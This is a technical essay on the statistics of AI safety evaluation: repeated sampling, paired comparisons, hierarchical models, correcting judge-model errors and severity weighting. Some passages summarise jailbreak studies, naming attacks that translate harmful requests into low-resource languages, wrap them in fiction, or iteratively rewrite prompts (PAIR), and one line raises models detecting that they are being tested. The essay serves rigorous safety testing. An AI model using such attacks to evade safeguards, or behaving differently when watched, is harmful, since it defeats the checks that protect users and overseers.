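*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 responses, 20 per prompt. Responses to the same prompt were correlated, with an ICC of 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size to 407. Even a modest correlation can reduce it substantially when each prompt has many responses.

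But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found almost no clustering in Chatbot Arena, because hardly any prompt appears twice on the site, where users write their own prompts and vote on the answers.

The best evidence on repeated samples in safety tests comes from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026). Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 runs.

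For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sample matched the majority label across multiple samples 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, where the model nearly always picks its most likely next word, and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that single-shot testing is unreliable and recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and ten when pooling across temperatures.

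That advice suits a developer who wants to know which prompts a model fails, but it doesn't follow for one who wants to compare average failure rates. A single sample may mislabel a prompt, but its probability of failing equals the prompt's own failure rate, so the errors average out over the set. For a fixed number of trials, new prompts reduce the variance of the average more than repeats do whenever the ICC is above 0.

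Larsen doesn't report an ICC, but the figures for Llama suggest a high one. The full-compliance rate was 45.9% on the 112 requests for copyrighted material, compared with 5.9% on the whole set. If both figures use the same labels, the copyright requests made up an eighth of the prompts but accounted for nearly all the full compliance, and that difference alone would imply an ICC of about 0.4 or more. A tester who included half as many copyright requests would have measured a failure rate about half as high.

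*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test with 100 samples for every combination of prompt and temperature. This measures the failure rate of each prompt well. But if the ICC is 0.5, taking 100 samples of one prompt gives a slightly less precise estimate of the average failure rate across prompts than taking one sample of each of two prompts.

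The same limit applies to repeated ratings by one judge model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same judge model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

Some evaluators check how much the problem matters. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether AI agents attempt forbidden actions under different system prompts, with three runs per configuration. Their significance test treats the runs as independent, which they acknowledge makes it too lenient. When they kept one random run per configuration, 13 of their 16 significant comparisons remained significant. Discarding two-thirds of the data makes significance harder to reach, but the check is still lenient because some clustering remains. The 84 results left in each comparison group come from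 42 scenarios in two wordings each.

### Template families and clean records

Prompts can also be correlated without being identical. Kaur points out that benchmark authors write prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. With an ICC of 0.1 within families, the design effect is 1.9 for 10 prompts per family and 3.4 for 25, and at 3.4 the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

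Correlation within families weakens the clean records discussed in the previous section, but by less than the design effect suggests. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 520 independent trials 0.5% of the time. If the 520 prompts come from 52 families of ten with an ICC of 0.1, the effective sample size is 274, and putting that into the same formula raises the probability to 6.4%. Kaur calls this substitution a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate drawn from a Beta distribution. Under that model the probability is 2.6%, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run is about 0.8%, compared with 0.57% for independent trials.

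Kaur's example of unclear reporting is the model card for Claude 2, where Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the failure rate per response could be anything from 0.24% to 1.2%. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures, and none gave enough information to work out the clustering. Kaur asks developers to publish the unit they counted, the number of samples per prompt, and the ICC or effective sample size.

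### What shared prompts cancel out

Suppose X and Y each answer the same 100 prompts once, and X fails 5 and Y fails 15, as in the earlier example. The independent formula uses only those totals. The paired results contain more information:

| | Y passes | Y fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **X passes** | 84 | 11 |
| **X fails** | 1 | 4 |

The 88 prompts on which the candidates had the same result don't affect the gap, which is (11 − 1)/100, or 10 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the variance of a paired difference as

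Var(Y − X) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

For pass/fail results, the variance of the difference between two candidates on the same prompt equals the share of prompts on which they differ, minus the square of the gap between their pass rates. Here it is 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11. The formula for independent trials gives 0.0475 + 0.1275 = 0.175, so a developer who used it would run about 60% more trials than needed. For an 80% chance of a decision with ρ = ½ and θ = 0.90, using the paired variance reduces the number of prompts from about 200 to about 125.

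The posterior needs a distribution over all four cells of the table. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and the update again consists of adding the counts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* uses it for a classifier's true and false positives and negatives, but it works for any such table. Starting with ½ in each cell gives each candidate's failure rate a flat prior. (The more obvious choice of 1 in each cell doesn't, because it gives each candidate an extra imaginary failure and an extra pass.)

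This prior gives each candidate the same posterior as before, Beta(6, 96) for X and Beta(16, 86) for Y, but the two are now correlated, and P(better) rises from 0.874 to about 0.93. At θ = 0.90 and a tie weight of 0, the developer can now select X, which was not possible under the independent calculation.

Pairing helps only if the candidates tend to fail on the same prompts. If X and Y had no failures in common, the variance would be 0.19, slightly more than the independent formula gives. If X never fails, the covariance is zero and pairing doesn't change the variance.

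Published estimates of the gain come mostly from tests of ability, not safety. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is often close to the variance of one model alone, about half of what the independent formula gives. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports that the paired variance for vision models ranged from about a third of the unpaired variance to nearly all of it, depending on how the images were altered. It is not known whether two language models share safety failures as often as they share wrong answers, so a developer should measure the overlap before relying on it to run a smaller test.

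*Who Gets Named* argues that when every model answers the same prompts, prompt differences no longer add noise to a comparison between models, so widening the error bars by the design effect "would correct in the wrong direction". This is right for difficulty that all the models share, but a prompt can also be especially hard for one model. Lamberti's ICC of 0.95 is for paired differences, which already exclude shared difficulty, so the remaining clustering shows that some tasks consistently favoured one method of giving feedback.

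### These prompts, or prompts like them?

The developer's question determines how much of the remaining variation counts as uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the test.

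For N shared prompts with m samples per candidate, the variance of the observed gap is

(B + W/m)/N,

where B is the variance of the true gap from prompt to prompt, and W is the sampling variance of the two candidates on a single prompt, added together and averaged over the prompts. Both B and W matter for conclusions about similar prompts. For conclusions about the same N prompts, B drops out, because there is no doubt about which prompts the developer used.

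The table uses the earlier example, in which X failed 80 of 1,000 trials and Y failed 150, again with a 5-point margin and an ICC of 0.5. Where the candidates share prompts, the calculations use an assumed correlation of 0.6 between their per-prompt failure rates.

| How the developer treats the data | Standard deviation of the gap | Score at ρ = 0 | Score at ρ = ½ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 independent trials per candidate | 1.4 points | 0.92 | 0.96 |
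| Separate sets of 100 prompts, 10 samples each | 3.3 points | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| One shared set, conclusions about similar prompts | 2.3 points | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| One shared set, conclusions about those prompts only | 1.0 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first row, which the published design would calculate, overstates the certainty about similar prompts and understates it for the prompts in the test. According to NIST's summary of the report, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the example, a developer could be almost sure that X is safer by more than the margin on this test and still have reasonable doubts about the next test.

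The narrower question, about the test prompts alone, is the right one when those prompts are the requirement, such as a fixed list of requests that a contract says the model must refuse. Most developers need the wider question, about similar prompts, because users will send prompts that aren't in the test set. Even then, "similar prompts" means only prompts that the same authors could have written with the same templates. Lamberti, for example, defines the population as the tasks that the study's templates can generate. A larger sample from those templates doesn't show how a model responds to a new kind of attack.

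*Don't Pass@k* has a closed-form posterior for the narrower question. It gives every prompt its own flat prior and averages the results. The paper proves that this doesn't change how models rank when each gets the same number of samples per prompt. However, it distorts a margin when failures are uncommon. With 10 samples per prompt, a prompt that never fails gets an estimated failure rate of 1/12, or 8.3%. X's estimated failure rate rises from 8% to 15.0% and Y's from 15% to 20.8%, so the gap shrinks from 7 points to 5.8. A developer who uses this method with a margin needs a prior that puts more weight on low failure rates.

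### Models with a level for prompts

To answer the wider question, a developer can use a hierarchical model, which estimates both the average failure rate and how much the rate varies between prompts. The simplest is the beta-binomial model in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. If a candidate's average failure rate is p, the failure rate on each prompt is drawn from Beta(κp, κ(1 − p)), where a larger κ makes the rates more similar across prompts. The ICC is 1/(κ + 1), so κ = 1 corresponds to an ICC of 0.5.

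The calculation takes a few lines of code:

1. Draw many pairs of p and κ from their priors.
2. Weight each pair by the probability of the observed failure counts, multiplied across the prompts.
3. Resample the pairs in proportion to their weights, and keep the values of p.

In the paper's simulations, this was the only method whose intervals contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. The test was favourable, because the simulated data came from the method's own model and priors. The prior on κ is exponential with a mean of 1, so only about one draw in 10,000 has a κ above 9, which corresponds to an ICC below 0.1. A developer whose prompts are only weakly correlated should use a much wider prior.

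This model treats each candidate separately, so it corrects for clustering but not for pairing. The paper's paired model accounts for pairing but not clustering, using one result per candidate on each prompt. It estimates the correlation between the two candidates' results, with a prior that favours positive values. The paper recommends the paired model over the unpaired version, but describes the unpaired version as a reasonable and simpler alternative.

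A multilevel regression can handle both at once. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for data with several levels, such as repeats within questions, questions within topics and topics within subject areas. They warn that "flat" models, which ignore these levels, produce overconfident conclusions. Their models share information between groups, so an estimate based on few trials moves towards the average of similar groups. For a selection trial, a suitable model is

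log-odds of failure = α_k + u_i + v_ki.

Here α_k is the general tendency of candidate k to fail, u_i is the difficulty of prompt i shared by all candidates, and v_ki is any extra difficulty specific to candidate k. The shared term u_i accounts for the pairing that comes from testing every candidate on the same prompts. A developer whose prompts come from template families can add a similar shared term and candidate-specific term for each family.

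The margin must then apply to the average failure rate over prompts, not to α_k. If α_k is −4 and the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 2, the model fails 1.8% of the time on a typical prompt but about 6.8% on average, because a few hard prompts account for most of the failures.

These models also have drawbacks. Keller and colleagues found that their model gave narrower intervals than simpler methods only when its assumptions suited the data. Luettgau and colleagues say the hardest part of using theirs is checking that a fit has worked properly.

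### The selection score for clustered, paired data

The score is defined the same way, but P(better) and P(within) now come from the joint posterior of the failure rates. The developer draws p_X and p_Y together from the fitted model and counts how often the gap between them exceeds the margin and how often it lies within the margin. With three or more candidates, the developer draws all the failure rates together and shares the credit for ties as before.

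With a reasonable number of prompts and failures, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer. For each prompt, take Y's share of failures minus X's. Let g be the mean of these differences and s their standard deviation over the N prompts. The standard error is then e = s/√N, and

λ* ≈ Φ((g − d)/e) + ρ × [Φ((g + d)/e) − Φ((g − d)/e)],

where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value. There is no need to estimate the ICC or the correlation between the candidates, because s already reflects both. If the prompts come in families, the developer should average within each family first and count families instead of prompts.

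The shortcut is unreliable when failures are rare. If neither candidate fails, s is zero and the formula gives no usable result. Even without clustering, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that nominal 95% normal-theory intervals had only 92.5% coverage with 100 questions. With fewer than a few hundred prompts, or only a handful of failures, the hierarchical model is the safer choice.

### How many prompts, and how many samples of each?

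The sample-size formula from the section on trial numbers needs one change, which is to replace V with B + W/m. It then gives the number of prompts:

N ≈ (B + W/m) × [(z_θ + z_c)/(D − d)]².

The table applies it to candidates with true failure rates of 5% and 15%, for an 80% chance of a decision with ρ = ½ and θ = 0.90. The ICC is again 0.5, and the correlation between the candidates on shared prompts is 0.6, so B is about 0.041 and W is about 0.088.

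| Samples per prompt | Shared prompts needed | Trials per candidate | Prompts per candidate if not shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 145 | 145 | 198 |
| 2 | 96 | 192 | 149 |
| 5 | 66 | 330 | 119 |
| 10 | 56 | 560 | 109 |
| 50 | 48 | 2,400 | 101 |

With one sample per prompt, testing every model on the same prompts reduces the number of trials by about a quarter. Taking ten samples per prompt instead of one cuts the number of prompts by more than half but almost quadruples the number of trials. At least 46 shared prompts are needed, however many samples are taken from each.

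If new prompts cost nothing, one sample of each is the most efficient plan. If an expert has to write and check each prompt, repeats become worthwhile. When a new prompt costs c times as much as sampling and scoring both candidates once, the cheapest design uses about

m = √(c × W/B)

samples per prompt. For the candidates in the table, m is between 4 and 5 if c is 10.

Wang found that W is usually larger than B when two language models answer the same questions, which favours repeats. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging over many samples reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. But the balance depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, another programming test, W dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and B at 0.2. At temperature 0, where Larsen's single samples nearly always matched the majority, repeats would add little. Raising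 the temperature to make repeats more useful would change the failure rate being measured, so tests should use the temperature that users will get. Estimating the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is a different goal and needs its own plan.

A small pilot can provide estimates of B and W if each candidate answers each prompt at least twice. If f₁ and f₂ are the shares of failures in each candidate's m samples on a prompt, the average of [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] × m/(m − 1) over the prompts estimates W, and s² − W/m estimates B. With only 20 or 30 prompts, the estimate of B will be rough and may be negative. It is usually safer to assume B = ICC × V, as if the candidates had nothing in common. In the example, that means planning for 119 prompts instead of 66, with five samples each.

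## What if the pass/fail label is wrong?

More prompts make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct wrong labels. The posterior rule treats the failure count as correct. In a model test, that count comes from a judge, often another language model, which misses some unsafe outputs and flags some safe ones.

### How judge errors change a failure rate

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe outputs that it labels unsafe. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe outputs that it labels unsafe. If a candidate's true failure rate is p, the expected observed rate is

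q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can appear to differ even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the observed rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second.

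Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mislabelled as harmful. The judges rarely made this error with other models.

When failures are rare, nearly all outputs are safe, so the FPR has a much larger effect than the TPR. Suppose X is the safer candidate, but the judge wrongly flags X's safe outputs twice as often as Y's:

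| | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True failure rate | 0.5% | 1% |
| TPR | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 2% | 1% |
| Observed failure rate | 2.44% | 1.89% |
| Share of flagged outputs that are really unsafe | 18% | 48% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 98.0% | 98.9% |

Y has twice X's true failure rate but looks safer, even though the judge labels at least 98% of each candidate's outputs correctly. The order reverses when the safer model's FPR exceeds the other's by more than about the TPR times the gap between their true failure rates. That product is only 0.45 percentage points here. If the true failure rates were 5% and 15%, the same judge would give measured rates of about 6% and 14%, which are in the right order.

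### Why more trials make it worse

As trials accumulate, each candidate's posterior narrows around the observed rate, q, not the true rate, p. The statistical model has no term for judge error, so it counts the gap between 2.44% and 1.89% as a real difference in safety. The next table uses normal approximations, with no margin and θ = 0.90.

| Trials per candidate | Probability that Y is safer, in a typical study | Studies that select Y | Studies that select X |
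| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 33% | 2% |
| 3,900 | 0.95 | 65% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | 92% | under 0.1% |

A study with 3,900 trials per candidate would select X about 90% of the time if the labels were perfect (see the section on rare failures), but with this judge it selects the less safe model about two times in three.

If the judge has the same error rates on both candidates and does better than chance, its errors shrink the gap between them but can't reverse their expected order. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% for both, the observed rates are 1.45% and 1.89%, and the developer would need about 10,900 trials per candidate instead of 3,900. The errors also affect a ratio margin, because they reduce a true ratio of 2 to an observed ratio of 1.3.

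A test with no flagged outputs is weaker evidence of safety if the judge misses some failures. If 520 trials produce no flags, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57% with a perfect judge, but almost 1% with a judge that catches only 60% of unsafe outputs.

### How often real judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four published safety judges on outputs from four open models. The models were given 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, both directly and through four kinds of attack. Human labellers rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would score 50%, the judges scored only slightly higher on average.

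Accuracy also depended on which model had produced the output. On direct requests, the judge released with HarmBench correctly labeled 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Such differences in accuracy between models can reverse a selection.

The study's sample makes the judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged every output that the human labellers saw, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. It therefore can't give an FPR over all of a model's outputs or show how many unsafe outputs StrongREJECT missed. It does show that a flag can be weak evidence of harm. By the study's counts, humans found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, or 22% (the study's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). That is close to the 18% for X in the example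 above.

Combining several judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but a developer who does this no longer learns how the candidates respond to the other requests.

False positives also build up when a tester makes many attempts per request and counts the request as a failure if the judge flags any of them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as failures after 50 independent attempts at each. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

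Nguyen and colleagues also compared three scoring procedures. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 harmful requests. The first procedure, keyword matching, counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. The second was a fine-tuned classifier. The third was Qwen3-30B, a larger language model that used written criteria to score how specific and convincing each answer was.

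The procedures disagreed most about attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. Keyword matching counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, the classifier 62.7% and Qwen3-30B 2.7%. When the researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No procedure was always the strictest. For an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction, the classifier counted no attempts as successful and Qwen3-30B counted 37.3%.

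The results are more reassuring for choosing a model. On average over the eight attacks, all three procedures ranked Llama 2 as the safest model and Vicuna as the least safe. But a developer who tested with only one attack could have reached a different answer. The table shows the success rates for PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

| Scoring procedure | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
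| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword matching | 88% | 90% | 96% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 60% | 34% | 44% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 8% | 20% | 34% |

If the 50 requests count as independent trials, the posterior rule with flat priors and no margin gives a probability above 0.99 that Qwen3 is safer than Llama 2 when it uses the classifier's labels. With Qwen3-30B's labels, it gives a probability of about 0.95 that Llama 2 is safer. Both probabilities exceed the threshold θ = 0.90.

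Nguyen and colleagues note that such disagreement doesn't show which procedure is wrong, since the procedures define success differently. They had no independent human labels for the main comparison, and Qwen3-30B also guided PAIR's search. In a separate experiment, they sent Llama 2 each unchanged request 100 times. Keyword matching counted a success on every request, Qwen3-30B counted one on 50% of them, and one of the researchers, reading informally, counted one on about 42%.

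### Evidence that rankings survive

In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement between a judge and humans. They tested 37 models with jailbreak prompts written for ten countries and used GPT-5.2 as the judge. On 700 responses from seven of the countries, GPT-5.2 agreed with a native-speaking annotator 82.9% of the time. The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations in which they flipped labels at random, at about the rate of the observed disagreements. The model rankings barely changed, with average rank correlations between 0.933 and 0.975, where 1 means an identical order.

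The judge, GPT-5.2, flagged only 2.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses. If it does better than chance, it wrongly flagged at most about 3% of that model's safe responses. This is consistent with the near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because a judge can be right about nearly all ordinary refusals and still be unreliable on outputs that another judge has flagged.

But the simulations test the less dangerous kind of error. Random flips at the same rates for every model move all the observed rates closer together but leave their expected order unchanged. Choi and colleagues say their results don't rule out systematic bias, such as a judge that misreads one model's style. The attack success rates of their ten leading models also ranged from 2.8% to 98.8%, so even a sizeable error would rarely change the order. A much smaller error could reverse the order when a developer compares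 failure rates of 0.5% and 1%.

### Why a good agreement score is not enough

Developers often check a judge against a few human labels and, if agreement is high, treat its labels as correct. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows why this is unsafe. In one set of simulations with pass/fail labels, the judge's agreement with humans reached 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tests at the 5% level still found nonexistent differences about 37% of the time.

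Arawjo also gives an example with 860 real essays on four topics. Six judge models scored the essays, and their average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained human raters. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). After a correction based on 30 human labels per topic, the difference in the judges' scores was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

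### Correcting the rates with human labels

If the judge's error rates are known, the developer can solve the formula for the true failure rate:

p = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models used as judges. In the example, the correction recovers the true rates of 0.5% for X and 1% for Y.

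The developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from human labels, separately for each candidate. If the developer pools the labels and uses an average FPR of 1.5% for both, the corrected rates are 1.1% for X and 0.4% for Y, so the correction makes the wrong answer look stronger. Lee and colleagues prove that error rates from one set of outputs remain valid on another if the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is really correct. That condition is likely to fail when the two candidates have different styles.

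Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a failure in real data, though on exam questions rather than safety tests. On biology questions, one judge's TPR minus its FPR was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. A value of 0 means that the judge's labels carry no information. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced an estimated difference that was negative with high confidence, when the true difference was positive.

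The estimated error rates are uncertain too, and the selection score has to reflect this. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. If the judge labels n outputs, and humans label S safe and U unsafe outputs to measure the judge's errors, it is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/S + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/U] / (TPR − FPR)².

More trials shrink only the first term. When p is small, the second term dominates the remaining ones, so uncertainty about the FPR limits precision regardless of the number of trials, and only human labels can reduce that uncertainty.

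Arawjo leaves a Bayesian version of such corrections to future work, but a developer can build one for the selection score from standard parts:

1. For each candidate, have humans label a random sample of outputs without seeing the judge's label or the candidate's name.
2. Draw a failure rate from Beta(1 + unsafe, 1 + safe), a TPR from Beta(1 + caught, 1 + missed) and an FPR from Beta(1 + false alarms, 1 + correct passes), using the counts in that sample.
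3. Weight each draw by the binomial probability of the number of flags among the outputs that humans didn't label, given the observed rate, q, that the draw implies.
4. Resample the draws in proportion to their weights, and use the failure rates to calculate the score as before.

This version assumes independent trials. If prompts are repeated or shared, the failure rates need the prompt-level terms from the previous section. Unlike the simple formula, this version also keeps every failure rate between 0 and 1. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited whether language models recommend items that don't exist in a catalogue. For one dataset, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

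Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, but that is far too few when failures are rare. A random sample of 30 outputs from X would contain an unsafe one only about 14% of the time, so it would provide almost no information about the TPR. The judge and the humans might also agree on all 30, and a correction would then treat the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labels in that case, one false positive and one false negative. The flat priors in step 2 have a similar effect, but with so few labels the result depends heavily on the priors.

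### What the correction costs

The table shows what a developer needs for a 90% chance of selecting X over Y, with no margin and θ = 0.90. The figures are normal approximations for the judge in the example.

| Approach | Human labels | Judge-labelled trials per candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans label everything | 3,900 per candidate | none |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | at least 9,800 per candidate | unlimited |
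| Prediction-powered inference | 2,800 per candidate | 20,000 |
| Humans check flagged outputs only | about 110 for X and 80 for Y | 4,300 |

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, a judge saves human labels only if its false positive rate is lower than the failure rate it is supposed to measure. Otherwise, the correction needs more labels than using no judge at all, because it uses them only to measure the judge's errors and leaves out the failures that humans find directly.

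Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends, uses both kinds of information. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample, then adjusts it according to how the judge's rate on all the outputs differs from the judge's rate on that sample. If humans label L of n outputs, and r is the correlation between the human and judge labels, the result is as precise as

L / [1 − r² × (1 − L/n)]

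human labels alone. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that r² should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 isn't worth using. In the example, r² is 0.42 for Y but only 0.16 for X, even though the judge is 98% accurate on X. When failures are more common, the judge is much more useful. For a failure rate of 15% and an FPR of 2%, r² is 0.77, and each human label can be worth as much as four.

With 10,000 judge-labelled trials and 1,000 random human labels per candidate, a typical study gives a probability of about 0.94 that X is safer. Without the correction, the same trials give a probability of 0.996 that Y is safer. Most of the improvement comes from the human labels, since 1,000 of them per candidate would give about 0.90 without the judge.

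Checking only the flagged outputs takes far less work because there are so few of them. This removes the false positives, which caused the reversal in the example, but not the missed failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes the same partial correction when it multiplies each attack success rate by the share of flags that humans confirmed. The order can still reverse if the share of failures the judge catches is less than half as large for Y as for X. Humans would have to read unflagged outputs to find that out, and even if they read 1,000 and find no failures, the judge could still be missing failures in up to 0.3% of outputs.

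A reasonable compromise is to check every flagged output and a random sample of the others, then weight each label by how many outputs it represents. Survey statisticians routinely use such designs. But the procedure above and Arawjo's tests both assume a simple random sample, so the developer would have to adapt the calculation.

Human labels also contain errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. If labellers wrongly marked even 1% of safe outputs as unsafe, those mistakes would outnumber X's real failures two to one, so it is worth having a second person check every output that the first marks as unsafe.

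### What a binary label leaves out

Even a correct pass/fail label doesn't distinguish mild failures from severe ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial, heavily caveated compliance the same as full compliance. Choi and colleagues' attack success rate combines three levels of severity, from "Soft Unsafe", where the model gives only partial or indirect guidance, to "Critical Unsafe", the most severe.

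Suppose X fails 5 of 1,000 trials and Y fails 11, and all the labels are correct. With flat priors and no margin, the probability that X has the lower failure rate is 0.93, so the rule selects X at θ = 0.90. Suppose also that four of X's failures are complete instructions for causing serious harm and one is a vague hint, while one of Y's is complete instructions and ten are vague hints. If complete instructions do w times as much harm as a hint, X's total harm is 4w + 1 and Y's is w + 10, so the rule selects the more harmful model whenever w is above 3. With w = 10, X's total is 41 and Y's is 20.

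The developer can score harm by giving each severity level a weight and estimating the levels' probabilities with a Dirichlet posterior. The selection score then compares the candidates' expected harm per trial. Like the margin, the weights are a judgement about consequences, and the developer should set them before the test. The comparison is less certain than one would expect from the number of failures, because it depends mostly on the few worst outputs. With w = 10, the probability that X does more harm than Y is only about 0.8.

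Severity grades should come from people, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no consistent relationship between individual judges' scores and human ratings of harm. If humans already check every flagged output, they can grade its severity at the same time.

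## Does the model that is safest under test stay safest in use?

A selection trial treats each candidate as having a single failure rate, the same in use as in the test. In practice, the rate depends on how many times someone tries, how the harmful request reaches the model, and perhaps whether the model can detect that it is being tested. If a change in these conditions raised every candidate's rate by the same amount, all the models would be less safe than they looked, but the developer would still choose the same one, because the choice goes wrong only when the candidates' order changes.

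### One attempt or many

The one-shot failure rate is the probability that a single response to a prompt is unsafe, averaged over the prompts. The any-of-k failure rate is the probability that at least one of k responses to the same prompt is unsafe (k is now a number of attempts, not the label of a candidate). If a model fails on prompt i with probability pᵢ and the attempts are independent,

any-of-k rate = average over prompts of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

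In a new example, model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B always fails on 2% of the prompts and never fails on the rest. The table shows the share of prompts on which each model gives at least one unsafe response. It also includes a third model, which has an average failure rate of 1% but an intra-prompt correlation (ICC) of 0.5.

| Attempts per prompt | Model A | 1% on average, ICC 0.5 | Model B |
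| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% | 2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 7% | 2% |

A is safer when each prompt is tried once, the two models are almost equal at two attempts, and B is safer at three or more. If the developer sends 1,000 prompts once each, a typical study gives 10 failures for A and 20 for B, and under the posterior rule with flat priors and no margin, the probability that A is safer is 0.96. If the developer sends each prompt 100 times and counts the prompts with any failure, B is clearly safer. Both results are correct, because the first measures the risk of failure in one attempt and the second measures the risk of at least one failure in 100.

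The any-of-k rate grows fastest when a model's failures are spread thinly over many prompts. The ICC, which only reduces the effective sample size in a comparison of one-shot rates, is part of what the developer wants to know here. The beta-binomial model described earlier, with average failure rate p and similarity κ, already contains the answer:

any-of-k rate = 1 − ∏ⱼ [κ(1 − p) + j]/(κ + j), for j from 0 to k − 1.

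The developer can calculate this for each posterior draw of p and κ, then compute the selection score from the results in the usual way.

Which rate to use depends on the harm. If each unsafe output does its own damage, as an insult does, total harm rises with the one-shot rate. If one success gives an attacker everything they wanted, as with working instructions for a weapon, the any-of-k rate is the better one to use, with k set to the number of attempts a determined person would make. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends choosing a series of attempt limits before the test and reporting results for each. Otherwise a developer could pick the k that favours a preferred model.

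### Do real models change places?

Chouldechova and colleagues measured both rates by sending 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models under 49 sampling settings, with 49 responses per prompt at each setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which was often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts. A developer comparing two of these settings could therefore find them tied at one attempt per prompt but clearly different at 49.

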